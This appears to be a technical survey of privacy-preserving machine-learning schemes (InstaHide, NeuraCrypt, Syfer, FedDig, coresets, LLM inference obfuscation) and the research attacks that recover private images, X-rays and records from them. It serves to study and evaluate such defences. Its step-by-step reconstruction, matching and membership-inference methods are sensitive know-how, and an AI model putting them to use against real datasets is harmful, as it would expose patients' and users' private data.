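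The designers also argued that owners could release fewer encodings by training a model on public images first and then using the private ones for only ten epochs. They reported 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this approach and said that Carlini's team had agreed the attack would probably fail. Their third suggestion was to use InstaHide only to classify new images with a finished model. They said the server would then see just one encoding of each image.

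Carlini and colleagues tested the extreme case of a single encoding per private image. They mixed each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with three others from a "public" set of 9,900. To guess the missing signs, they trained a generative adversarial network to turn the absolute values of a blend back into a plausible blend. Such a network learns to produce realistic images by generating ones that a second network classifies as real. They then compared the result with every public image, subtracted the most similar one, and repeated this twice. The attack found all three public images in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. When the network restored the signs well, the subtraction left a nearly perfect copy of the private photograph.

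The attack shows that releasing only one encoding doesn't guarantee privacy, and that any safety would depend partly on keeping the "public" images secret. It doesn't show that every encoding released alone is unsafe, because it assumes that the attacker has the whole public set, which was small in this test, and knows what kind of images the owner mixed. Each blend in the test also contained only one private image, whereas InstaHide normally uses two.

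The suggestion to use InstaHide only for classification has another weakness. The designers' procedure encodes each new photograph about ten times, and a server that receives these encodings together does not need to work out which ones come from the same photograph. Without labels, however, it would have to estimate the mixing weights.

Their fourth argument was that in federated learning an attacker sees only model updates, never the encodings. Neither side had tested this in 2020. The argument also doesn't apply when an owner sends encodings directly to a cloud company.

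### Shifting and rotating the images first

Carlini's attack relies on each private image being aligned the same way in every encoding. An owner can disrupt this with data augmentation, a common training technique that randomly shifts, rotates or crops each image before use. The InstaHide code included augmentation, but the challenge did not use it. Luo and colleagues found that augmentation had little effect on the accuracy of a model trained on the encodings.

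Augmentation weakened the original attack. When it could move a pixel by up to a tenth of the image's width or height, the network that Carlini and colleagues designed to spot shared images reached only 71% accuracy. Least squares also performed worse, because it treated the misaligned pixels as noise and averaged away much of the detail.

Luo and colleagues designed a new attack for these conditions. Their first network compares encodings using the centre of each one and a shrunken copy of the whole, which makes it less sensitive to changes at the edges. It was 92% accurate. Within each group of encodings, they gave more influence to those in which the private image had a high weight. They passed the encodings through a network layer that shrinks and re-expands them, spreading each pixel's information over its neighbours so that small misalignments matter less. Finally, they merged the results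 and used a second network to remove the remaining noise. Training the two networks took about five hours in total.

The table gives the structural similarity between recovered and original images. "Slight" augmentation moves a pixel by up to 5% of the image's width or height, and "strong" augmentation by up to 25%.

| Images and attack | 10 encodings, slight | 50 encodings, slight | 50 encodings, strong |
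|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Celebrity faces, Carlini and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Celebrity faces, Luo and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Luo and colleagues trained the restoration network on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the attacker could recover faces without training on any. The results with ten encodings also suggest that training for fewer epochs, as has been proposed, would not prevent recovery, since even ten epochs produce about 20 encodings of each private image. The scores are well below 1, and some detail is missing, but the recovered images have recognisable shapes and roughly the right colours.

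Much of the improvement came from better grouping. On a third set of photographs, with ten encodings per image, Carlini's attack scored 0.41. Replacing only its comparison network raised the score to 0.51, the same as the full new attack's.

### When the attacker sees only model updates

In federated learning, a participant sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how each of the model's parameters should change to fit the participant's data better. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker searches for images that would produce the same gradient. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether InstaHide prevents such attacks. Four of the five researchers had designed InstaHide.

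They first showed that a leading attack of the time depended on two generous assumptions, that the attacker knew the labels of the private images and that the attacker knew certain averages the model computes over each batch (the set of images behind one gradient). Without those averages, the attack could not recognisably reconstruct even a single high-resolution photograph. They still gave the attacker both the labels and the averages in their main tests.

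An attacker must first recover InstaHide's encodings from the gradients, then recover the private images from those encodings. Huang and colleagues let the attacker observe 20 epochs of training. They also revealed which private images each encoding contained and with what weights, which a real attacker would have to work out. They used the version of InstaHide that mixes private images only with one another. The scores below measure how different the recovered images look from the originals, so higher scores mean better protection.

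| Defence | Model accuracy (%) | Difference, batch of 1 | Difference, batch of 16 | Difference, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Deleting the smallest 99.9% of gradient values | 83.6 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Mixup, k = 4 | 92.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide, k = 4, and deleting 90% of gradient values | 86.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

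Plain mixup gave little protection. With batches of 16, the recovered images were closer to the originals than with no defence, perhaps because the attacker could combine many blends of the same image. InstaHide gave better protection, but even with batches of 32 the outlines of the private images remained faintly visible. Using InstaHide and also deleting small gradient values made the images almost unrecognisable, but reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

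Huang and colleagues also estimate how long a full attack would take without this extra help. Recovering one image from undefended training takes about a quarter of a GPU hour. With InstaHide, they estimate 934 GPU hours for a participant with 5,000 images, and about 4.2 million GPU hours, or nearly 500 years on one GPU, for a participant with 500,000.

These figures make InstaHide look safer than it is, because the attack recovers the whole dataset at once. 934 GPU hours for 5,000 images is about 0.19 hours per image, less than it takes to attack undefended training one image at a time. For 500,000 images, it is about 8.4 hours per image. Almost all of the larger estimate comes from comparing every pair of encodings, and an attacker with a faster way to find matches would avoid most of that computation. However, the estimate assumes the grouping works on encodings recovered from gradients,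 which are noisier than the ones Carlini and colleagues had.

Attacks have since improved. *Defense Against Gradient Leakage Attacks via Learning to Obscure Data* (2022) describes an attack that adapts Carlini's regression step to this setting. *CENSOR* (2025) tests its own defence against newer gradient inversion attacks that search only among images a generative network can produce. Those attacks may not carry over directly to InstaHide, because the attacker must first recover a blend with random signs, which looks nothing like a photograph. Federated learning remains the setting where InstaHide has held up best, though the evidence consists of tests against particular attacks.

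### How many encodings an attacker needs

The challenge gave attackers plenty of data. It released 5,000 encodings of 100 images, which can form only 4,950 different pairs. Theorists have studied how few encodings are enough to recover the originals, using random Gaussian images because they can prove results for them.

Chen and colleagues obtained their bound of n^(4/3) encodings, for n private images mixed two at a time, with a three-step method. They first identify the public images in each encoding, using techniques from phase retrieval. They then measure how strongly the absolute values in two encodings vary together, which for Gaussian images reveals how many images the encodings share. This calculation serves the same purpose as Carlini's neural network. Finally, they look for a small set of encodings with a particular pattern of overlaps, from which they can solve for a few private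 images.

The number of encodings required grows quickly as the owner mixes more private images into each one. For n private images mixed k at a time, the bound is n^(k − 2/(k+1)) encodings. The exponent is 4/3 when k = 2 and 3.6 when k = 4, so 1,000 private images mixed four at a time would require tens of billions of encodings.

*InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* proves the lower n log n bound for two private images per encoding by treating each private image as a point and each encoding as a line joining two points. The attacker can tell which encodings share an image, and therefore which lines meet, but does not know where the points are. A theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney shows that, apart from a few tiny exceptions, knowing which lines meet is enough to reconstruct the network if it is connected. About n log n random lines are almost certainly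 enough to connect it.

This method finds the pairings quickly, but it recovers the pixels slowly because it tries every possible combination of missing signs, which takes 2^m attempts for m encodings. The same work proves that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Carlini and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee for gradient descent, but it took only about a minute on real photographs.

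Chen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetric Sparse Boolean Matrix Factorization and Applications*, then dealt with larger numbers of private images. They represented the problem as a table W, with a row for each encoding and a column for each private image. An entry is 1 if the encoding contains the image and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker knows only which encodings share a private image, and must work out W from that. With three or more private images per encoding, even deciding whether a given pattern of overlaps could have come from such a table is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. But InstaHide chooses its images at random, and they found a fast algorithm for random tables. It uses the overlaps between pairs of encodings to calculate how many images any three encodings have in common, then separates the columns using tensor decomposition, a standard technique.

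The number of encodings this needs grows only slightly faster than n × k, so mixing more private images does not make the pairings hard to find. Chen, Song and colleagues call the result the first provable attack on InstaHide whose complexity is polynomial in every parameter. But the attack assumes that the attacker knows exactly which encodings overlap, and Carlini's network was wrong about 9% of pairs. It also guarantees recovery only of pixel values at least roughly k times the average at their position. Few pixels in an ordinary photograph are that large, so the theorem is little help to a hospital in estimating how much of a scan an attacker could recover.

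### Blending since InstaHide

Researchers still use blending for privacy, but some recent schemes protect a trained model and release no blended images. *AdaMixup* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the mixing during training to make membership inference harder. *AugMixCloak* (2025) has the same goal but alters the images that users submit to the model. In one example, it blends 80% of a submitted dog image with 20% of a synthetic car image. The attacks on InstaHide do not apply to either scheme, because the attacker never receives a collection of blended training images.

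Mixup can also hinder model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to generate images resembling the people it learned to recognise. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the attack's accuracy was 86% against an ordinary model and 11% against one trained with mixup. Softening the labels without blending the images gave no protection. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) warns that a defence may merely make private features harder for one fixed attack to extract, leaving them exposed to an attack designed around the defence.

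Schemes that do release a disguised image have fared worse. Some use a neural network to hide a private image inside an ordinary-looking one. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) tests a general attack on one of these, AIRPNet, a system for restoring damaged images privately. Without any adaptation, the attack revealed recognisable content from the hidden images. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) calls InstaHide "decisively broken" and, instead of blending images, randomises the bits of each pixel in a way that satisfies a form of differential privacy.

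## Encoding data with a secret neural network

InstaHide blends several images and makes new random choices for every encoding. Another approach encodes each record separately, using the same secret function for all of them. The data owner draws this function at random and publishes its outputs, usually with the original labels. The function acts as a key, because an attacker may know how the owner drew it but not which function the owner drew.

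The owner has to encode every record with the same function, because a model learns from patterns across records and would find few if each record were encoded with a different function. Reusing the function also helps an attacker, because each published record provides more evidence about the same key.

### Shuffling pixels under a key

The simplest schemes of this kind scramble pixels. *Learnable Image Encryption* (Tanaka, 2018) divides an image into small square blocks and splits each colour value into its upper and lower four bits. It then reverses the brightness at some positions in each block and shuffles the values. A network can still learn from the result if its first layer reads exactly one block at a time, because the key moves each position to the same new place in every block.

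*Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to undo this kind of encryption completely. The attacker gets the owner's system to encrypt specially designed images and observes where each value ends up. The researchers had no attack that worked from the encrypted images alone.

Later designers shuffled the blocks as well, and *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network* (2020) gives every block its own pixel order. This makes the number of possible keys enormous. In an example from *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), a 1024 by 768 image is cut into 3,072 blocks, which an owner can arrange in 3,072! (3,072 × 3,071 × … × 1) ways. But an attacker does not have to try them all. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption for Privacy-preserving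 DNNs* (2022) uses only the encrypted images, first undoing the shuffling inside the blocks and then fitting the blocks together like jigsaw pieces. *Security Evaluation of Compressible and Learnable Image Encryption* (2023) extends the attack to a scheme that also rotates and inverts small blocks, using the same key for every block.

Researchers still propose such schemes. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) scrambles blocks, pixels and colour channels with a different key for each client. Separate keys limit the damage if one key leaks, but they would not by themselves stop a jigsaw attack, which does not need a key.

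### How NeuraCrypt encodes an X-ray

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh et al., 2021) replaced the scrambling with a neural network. It was meant to let hospitals post encoded X-rays publicly, so that anyone could train a diagnostic model on them. The hospital proceeds as follows.

1. It fills a seven-layer network with random weights and never trains it. The roughly 23 million parameters are the key.
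2. It cuts each X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches of 16 by 16.
3. It passes each patch separately through all but the end of the network.
4. It adds a list of random numbers that marks the patch's position in the image. The hospital draws these lists once and uses them for every X-ray.
5. It passes the result through the final layer, which gives 2,048 numbers per patch.
6. It shuffles the 256 encoded patches, in a new order for each X-ray, and publishes them with the diagnosis.

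The encoding contains eight times as many numbers as the X-ray has pixels, so any protection has to come from keeping the weights secret. Yala and colleagues assume that an attacker who learned the weights could easily recover the original images.

A classifier can learn from these encodings because patches that look alike produce similar lists of numbers. The shuffling does little to hinder learning, since each list also contains some information about the patch's position. Yala and colleagues used a vision transformer, a type of network that can treat an image as an unordered set of patches.

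The encodings were tested on two public collections of chest X-rays, with five conditions to detect. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. On one collection the average AUC was 80% with either raw or encoded images. On the other it was 77% with raw images and 79% with encoded ones. When two simulated hospitals pooled their X-rays but used different keys, the model scored 82%, the same as with pooled raw images. The shared labels allow the model to learn that two very different-looking encodings can indicate the same disease. All these figures come from a small one-layer transformer, so they do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose compared with the best model it could train on raw images.

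### The privacy definition

Yala and colleagues call a scheme perfectly private if the encodings tell an attacker nothing about the hospital's images beyond what the labels already reveal. In symbols, for every possible private dataset X,

Pr[X | encodings and labels] = Pr[X | labels].

The attacker in this definition has unlimited computing power, knows every possible image and its label, and can classify every encoding correctly.

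They proved that a scheme with this property exists. For chest X-rays, the hospital would start with a list of all possible images, sorted into those that show pneumonia and those that don't. It would secretly shuffle each group and replace every X-ray with the one that has taken its place. An encoded pneumonia X-ray would then be equally likely to have come from any original in the pneumonia group. No hospital can do this, because it would need the complete list of possible X-rays with their correct labels.

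NeuraCrypt is an attempt to approximate the ideal. Yala and colleagues proved that applying a second random function after the first never reduces privacy, which is why they stacked layers. They stated that this guarantee does not extend to the actual network, so they tested its privacy with attacks. In one attack, they trained a substitute encoder until its outputs had a similar overall distribution to the real encodings. Against a single linear layer, the substitute's error was 0.43 times that of always guessing the average encoding. Against NeuraCrypt, it was 4.44 times that baseline, so the attack failed. They then published a challenge inviting others to find better attacks.

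### Matching every encoding to its original

In the first part of the challenge, the attacker receives a set of original X-rays and their encodings in random order, and must match each X-ray to its encoding. Random guessing gets one match right on average, however many images there are. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine.

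Carlini and colleagues knew NeuraCrypt's design, so they could generate as many random encoders as they liked. They used these to train two networks to predict whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The networks used only summary statistics, such as the average of the values and their spread, and were right up to 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. To compare whole images, the researchers searched for the best pairing of the 256 original patches with the 256 encoded ones. Combining the evidence from all the patches raised the accuracy above 95%.

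As with InstaHide, that accuracy was not enough by itself, because each encoding has only one true match among thousands of images. The first attempt to match every encoding to its image got only about 2% right.

The position markers allowed Carlini and colleagues to improve the rough matching. NeuraCrypt adds the same markers to every X-ray just before the final layer, and they remain detectable in the output. Two encoded patches from the same position have a larger inner product than two from different positions, so the researchers could put the patches of every encoding into the same order. They then used the rough matching to work out which position in the X-ray each place in that order represented. The few correct matches all gave the same answer, while the errors from the wrong matches largely cancelled out.

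With the patches in the right order, comparing images became much more reliable, and about half the matches were correct. Repeating the last two steps solved the challenge. The attackers then recovered the key by training a new network to turn each original into its matched encoding, which works even if some matches are wrong. By their count, about 60 correct pairs contain enough information to determine the whole encoder. They describe the result as boosting a 1% advantage into a complete break. A deeper encoder did not help, as the attack was equally successful on ordinary photographs encoded with 2, 7 or 15 layers.

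### What the attacker had to know

The attack matches known images to their encodings. It does not reconstruct X-rays that the attacker has never seen, and Carlini and colleagues say they cannot attack the encodings alone. But someone who already has a patient's X-ray could find its encoding and read the diagnosis published with it. Recovering the key also exposes any other X-ray that the hospital encodes with it, including those of future patients.

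NeuraCrypt's designers replied that the second part of their challenge, the important one, remained unsolved. In that part, the attacker has the encodings and other public X-rays, but none of the originals. The designers consider this the realistic case, because an attacker who already had all the originals would have no reason to attack. They also blamed the break on the ReLU function between layers in their current version.

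Carlini and colleagues answered that attackers can easily get some originals. A patient can have a scan at the hospital and ask for a copy. Modern encryption has to withstand an attacker who chooses messages and sees them encrypted, a much stronger attacker than the one in either part of the challenge. A hospital cannot withdraw data once it has published them, so an attack discovered ten years later would expose today's patients. These are good reasons not to rely on NeuraCrypt, though no one has shown that 60 scans collected in this way would be enough in practice. The attack began with every original, and matching is harder when the attacker doesn't have the originals for most of the encodings.

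Carlini and colleagues also proved that the ideal scheme is of little use as a design to imitate. To replace an X-ray with another that has the same diagnosis, an encoder must in effect know the diagnosis. Anyone with such an encoder could take one X-ray from a healthy patient and one from a sick patient, encode each under many different keys, and train a classifier on the results. To diagnose a new patient, they would encode the X-ray under many keys and take the majority vote of the classifier's predictions. A hospital with an ideal encoder would therefore not need anyone else to train its classifier. NeuraCrypt's designers point out that other perfectly private schemes may exist.

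In a follow-up paper, *PEOPL* (2023), Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues reproduced the break themselves, matching 89% of images and then recovering an encoder close to the original. They advise owners to remove any publicly available images from a dataset before encoding it, and say the method should not yet be used for sensitive data. They also tried a random encoder for text messages, which lowered the AUC for detecting spam from 99% to 89% on one half of the data and from 98% to 90% on the other. *Color-NeuraCrypt* (2023), an extension to colour photographs, acknowledges that the matching attack works on it too, and that an attack using only the encodings may be possible.

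### Syfer: training the encoder to resist matching

In *Syfer*, Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) accepted matching as the test and designed an encoder to withstand it. The encoder alternates public, trained layers with random layers that serve as the key. The researchers trained the public layers on a collection of X-rays, alongside two other networks. The training makes it as hard as possible for the first network to match originals to encodings made with unseen keys. It also keeps it easy for the second to reconstruct images encoded with a single fixed key, so that the encodings remain useful. The hospital also secretly shuffles the names of the labels, so "sick" may mean "healthy".

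Guesswork measures privacy as the number of guesses an attacker needs to match any one original to its encoding, trying pairs from most to least likely. Suppose there are two images and two possible keys, and the attacker knows that the owner picks the first key two thirds of the time. The attacker tries the two pairs that fit the first key, then the two that fit the second. This takes one guess if the owner picked the first key and three otherwise, so the average guesswork is 5/3. With 10,000 images, guessing at random gives a guesswork of about 10,000.

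| Encoding | Average guesswork | Average AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw images) | – | 0.86 |
| InstaHide, private images only | 1.0 | – |
| DP-Image (differentially private noise), strongest setting | 1,379 | 0.53 |
| Syfer without training | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Syfer | 8,476 | 0.78 |

The guesswork figures are for encodings released without labels, but nobody can train a diagnostic model on unlabeled encodings. When Yala and colleagues also released the true labels, average guesswork fell to between 36 and 80, depending on the disease. With shuffled labels, it was between 1,697 and 13,189.

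Shuffling the labels cannot protect patients well. With only two labels there are two possible assignments, so an attacker can run the true-label attack once for each and alternate between the two lists of guesses. This at most doubles the guesswork. For edema (fluid in the lungs), it would rise from 47 to no more than 94, whereas Yala and colleagues report 3,617. Their definition assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, but their figures come from particular neural networks that did not learn this strategy. They acknowledge that stronger attack models may succeed.

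### Attacks that need no originals

The dispute over NeuraCrypt was about whether an attacker would have any of the original records. In *Decoy*, Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked other secret encoders without any original records. In their setting, a company wants to predict something confidential, such as a building's electricity use, from public information such as the weather. It encodes the confidential values with a secret function and sends them to an outside provider, which trains a model. The provider knows only the type of encoding and the range of possible values.

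The difference between days of high and low use is usually the largest variation in such data, and the encoding has to preserve that difference for the model to learn it. The provider uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction in which the encoded records vary most, and gives each record a score along it. It then rescales the scores to the known range. If three days have scores of −3, 0 and 5 and the range is 0 to 100 kilowatts, the estimates are 0, 37.5 and 100.

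Segalini and colleagues tested this attack on three kinds of secret encoder, including a trained neural network. They also tested a second attack on data with added noise. The error was up to 95% lower than the error from always guessing the middle of the range. The first attack cannot determine whether the scores run from low to high or from high to low, and they counted whichever direction gave the better result. A real attacker would have to work out the direction, for example by using the fact that offices use less electricity on holidays. The attack recovers each record's overall level, which reveals a lot about electricity use but would reveal little about an X-ray.

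Their own scheme, Decoy, reshapes the data to vary equally in every direction, then applies a secret rotation. None of the range-only attacks they tried on its strongest versions did better than guessing the middle of the range. They also prove a minimum reconstruction error, but only when the first step gives the data a perfect bell-shaped distribution.

### Secret encoders for language models

Besides protecting training data, researchers now use secret encoders to protect the text people send to a language model in the cloud. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AloePri. The client secretly shuffles the model's vocabulary, so that each token (a word or part of a word) stands for another. It then changes the model's weights to match and uploads the model to the server. On a model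 with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and the attacks tested recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Several earlier methods lost more than 30% in accuracy and still exposed over half of the tokens.

A fixed shuffle of the vocabulary is a substitution cipher, which people can break by counting letters. If "the" becomes "lamp", it does so every time, so a server that sees enough text can look for the most common tokens to guess which words they replace. Lin and colleagues tested an attack of this type. The risk grows with the amount of text a client sends under one key. A 5% average gives equal weight to a patient's name and a comma.

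A related scheme has already failed. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) proposed KV-Cloak to protect the intermediate results that a language model stores while processing text. KV-Cloak transforms them with secret matrices and shuffles each block in a new random order. The paper calls brute-force recovery of the key infeasible because a block of b items has b! possible orders, or about 21 trillion for 16 items. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) nevertheless recovers tokens from data protected by KV-Cloak's default settings, so, as with the jigsaw attacks on images, the large number of possible keys did not make the data secure.

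*OSNIP* (2026) gives each user a separate key and trains the encoder to produce clearly different outputs under different keys. This is meant to prevent an attacker from training one decoder that works on every user's encoded data.

### How encryption differs

With properly used encryption, a server cannot determine whether two encrypted records contain the same image, similar images or unrelated ones, because even two encryptions of the same image look unrelated. The owner can also encrypt the labels. A secret encoder, by contrast, has to reveal similarities between records, because an ordinary training algorithm depends on them.

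*Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with handwritten digits and AES, the standard encryption method. When every image had its own key, a network trained on the encrypted digits was right 9.6% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits. When all the images shared one key and one starting value, a misuse of AES, accuracy rose to 36.9%, but only because the encryption leaked patterns.

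Some newer schemes use the terms of encryption without meeting its security standard. *MLQENABLER* (2026), which encodes databases for machine-learning queries, uses a trained network as its secret key. It trains that network until a second network can no longer distinguish the encoded records from random data. This training defeats only one attacker, while encryption has to defeat every efficient attacker. *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, Suh and Devadas, 2024) proves that no encoding that allows useful learning can offer cryptographic security in the worst case, and describes all existing schemes, including NeuraCrypt, as heuristic.

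A network can be trained on properly encrypted data, but not with ordinary software. In fully homomorphic encryption, the server uses special operations to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) uses this to train a network for a client, and since the finished model is also encrypted, the server learns neither the data nor the model. However, the method is slow. Yala and colleagues cite estimates that running a model this way takes 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as usual. Lin and colleagues cite BumbleBee, a cryptographic system that needs about eight minutes to produce one token from a fairly small language model.

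## Digests, coresets and embeddings: sharing features instead of records

NeuraCrypt relies on a secret function to protect each record. Many organisations share features without any secret and hope that the features alone hide the people they describe. Some average the features of several records into a digest. Others release a coreset, a small set of real records weighted by how many others each represents. Others use a neural network to turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the record's content. From 1,000 scans, a hospital could make 250 digests of four scans each, a coreset of 100 scans, or 1,000 embeddings.

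### How averages reveal individual records

Suppose a clinic reports that the mean age of four patients is 50. One patient leaves, and the clinic reports a new mean of 46. The first four ages add up to 4 × 50 = 200 and the remaining three to 3 × 46 = 138, so anyone who sees both means can work out that the patient who left was 62, although neither mean reveals this alone. Rounding both means to the nearest year helps only a little, because the patient's age must still be between 58.5 and 65.5.

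Every average is a linear equation whose unknowns are the records. If x is the list of unknown ages and each row of a table A holds the weights used in one average, the released averages are

b = Ax.

An attacker who knows A can solve for everyone's age once there are as many independent averages as people. For example, if the three possible pairs among three patients have mean ages of 40, 50 and 60, the patients are 30, 50 and 70. Fewer averages can still expose someone, as in the clinic example, if some combination of them cancels out everyone else's age. The same arithmetic works on images and feature vectors, one number at a time.

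If each record goes into only one average, an attacker can't combine averages to cancel out the other records, and so needs outside knowledge. Someone who already knows three of the four ages can work out the fourth from the mean.

In *FedMix* (Yoon, Shin and colleagues, 2021), participants in federated learning exchange averages of their raw images. Each participant blends its own images with the averages it receives, giving the averages a small weight. At a small weight, an image's effect on the training error is almost proportional to its pixel values, so one average image has nearly the same effect as all the images it was made from. On CIFAR-10, with two classes of image per participant, accuracy rose from 73.8% with ordinary federated learning to 81.2%. Blending with other participants' individual images would have given 88.2%. Averaging more images barely reduced accuracy, from 81.4%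 with five images per average to 81.2% when each participant averaged all of its roughly 800 images.

Yoon and colleagues did not test any attacks, but they warn that if participants update their averages whenever their data change, recipients may be able to identify the changed data, as in the clinic example. They suggest waiting to update until enough data have changed. Even an average over many records can describe a single person if all the records come from that person, as in their handwriting test, where each participant's images came from one writer.

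### How FedDig works

When a few companies or hospitals train a model together, each may hold kinds of data that the others lack. If one leaves, the model soon loses what it learned from that participant's data. FedDig, which averages features instead of pixels, lets the server continue training as if the participant were still there.

1. Every participant receives the same feature extractor, which is the first half of a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. In a test on handwritten characters, it turns each image into 256 numbers.
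2. The participant takes a weighted average of the features of four records, and averages their labels with the same weights.
3. The participant can also add random noise to the averaged features.
4. The participant sends its digests to the server once, at the start of training. Each record goes into only one digest.
5. While it trains the main model, the server also trains a small network that turns each digest into an artificial training example.
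6. If a participant leaves, the server trains on that participant's digests and artificial examples instead.

Hsu and colleagues tested this with four participants who held very different mixes of handwritten characters. With all four present, FedDig's accuracy was 84%, compared with 85% for standard federated learning and 87% for training on the pooled data. FedDig's accuracy hardly changed when the largest participant left for 100 rounds, while the standard methods' accuracy dropped sharply. FedDig's accuracy also held steady as all four participants left one after another. Each round of training took almost twice as long with FedDig.

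### What FedDig's recovery test left out

Hsu and colleagues offer two arguments that nobody can recover the original records from digests. The first calculates that an attacker who knows the average of four features and guesses the four values has a chance of at most about 23 in 4.3 billion of getting them right. For all 256 numbers in a digest, the chance is practically zero. Like the arguments from the number of possible keys in scrambled images, this calculation assumes that the attacker guesses blindly. It treats the 256 numbers as independent, which the features of a real image are not, and it counts only an exact match as a success, although an approximate copy could also violate someone's privacy. FedDig's features are also never negative, so wherever a digest without noise contains a zero, all four records must have a zero there.

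The second argument is an experiment in which an attacker intercepts the feature extractor, trains a decoder to reverse it, and runs the decoder on the digests. The results were unrecognisable to the eye. But the decoder had learned to reverse the features of single images, and the researchers gave it the averaged features of four. The experiment showed that decoding blended features produces a blurred image, which is little evidence of whether an attacker could separate the four images.

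Most of the protection in the handwriting test came from averaging. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a digest of one record is almost unprotected, because a decoder can recover the image. With a deeper extractor and colour photographs, their decoder failed to recover even single images, although its output still differed visibly from class to class.

They did not try an attacker who already knows some of the records. With equal weights, someone who has three of the four images can compute their features r₁, r₂ and r₃ and subtract them from the digest D:

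r₄ = 4D − r₁ − r₂ − r₃.

This gives the exact features of the fourth image, which the attacker can then decode as if nobody had averaged them.

They also did not test membership inference. An attacker with a patient's scan and the public extractor can check whether the scan fits a digest. Features are never negative, so if a quarter of any of the scan's feature values exceeds the digest's value at the same position, the scan did not go into that digest. A scan that fits none of the digests was not in the dataset, and one that fits a single digest probably was, if outsiders' scans rarely fit any. This check works only without noise, and nobody has measured how many outsiders it would rule out.

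A more ambitious attacker could search for images whose features match the shared average. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* describes an attack of this type from 2026 on averages of whole classes. It adjusts an image x step by step to minimise

‖φ(x) − p‖² + c × TV(x),

where φ is the feature extractor, p is the shared average, and TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the image smooth. The number c sets how much smoothness matters. To attack a FedDig digest, the attacker would have to search for four images at once.

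Repeated releases are another gap. FedDig sends its digests once and uses each record once, so subtraction does not work within a single release. But a hospital might join several projects that use the same extractor. Suppose it regroups the same 1,000 scans at random for each of five projects and sends 250 digests each time, with equal weights. An attacker who learns the groupings has 1,250 equations for each feature. Four are redundant, because every set of digests has the same total, but the other 1,246 would normally be enough to find all 1,000 values. An attacker who doesn't know the groupings would have to work them out first, as Carlini's team did for InstaHide.

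FedDig's optional noise is too weak to close these gaps. Hsu and colleagues use the standard method for differential privacy but scale the noise as if each average covered 20,000 records, when it covers four. Replacing one record can change a number in the digest by a quarter of the largest feature value, 5,000 times more than they allowed. At their setting of ε = 0.005, the real guarantee is ε = 25 for one number and far weaker for all 256 together. Their own pictures are consistent with this, because with noise alone at that setting, the server's artificial examples showed recognisable characters, which a true ε of 0.005 would practically rule out. Adding the right amount of noise to an average is possible, and belongs with the provable methods described later.

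Larger averages protect individuals better. *PROTEAN* (2025), a system for organisations to share knowledge of network attacks, averages the features of all an organisation's examples of each attack type. In its own test, a reconstruction attack recovered the typical profile of each type of network attack but no individual record. Such class averages, called prototypes, are also common in medical imaging, where a class can be very small. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, the prototype is that patient's features. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of the medical work, calls for testing shared prototypes with membership and reconstruction attacks.

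### Coresets publish some people's records

A coreset cannot protect the records it contains, because anyone who receives it can read them directly. *Sharing Models or Coresets* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure what a coreset reveals about people whose records are not in it.

To build its coreset, each site sorted its records into clusters and shared the average of each cluster, called its centre. It also shared some real records, chosen at random, with those far from every centre more likely to be picked. People with the most unusual records were therefore the most likely to have them shared in full.

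Lu and colleagues tested for membership by measuring the distance from a candidate record to every centre and training a network to tell members from non-members by these distances. They compared this with an attack on federated learning, stopping the federated training early so that the models had similar accuracy. They used two datasets, one recording which places people in Bangkok had visited and the other which products customers had bought.

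| Data and method | Model accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places, coreset of 1,500 | 65.0 | 55 |
| Places, federated learning | 65.9 | 57.4 |
| Purchases, coreset of 15,000 | 78.4 | 51 |
| Purchases, federated learning | 79.8 | 59.8 |

The attack figures for the coresets leave out the real records they contain, which Lu and colleagues counted as already exposed, so the coresets look safer in this comparison than they are. The purchases coreset contained 5,000 real records from 30,000 customers, so anyone who received it could identify one customer in six as a member, with almost no false positives. The 51% figure covers only the other customers.

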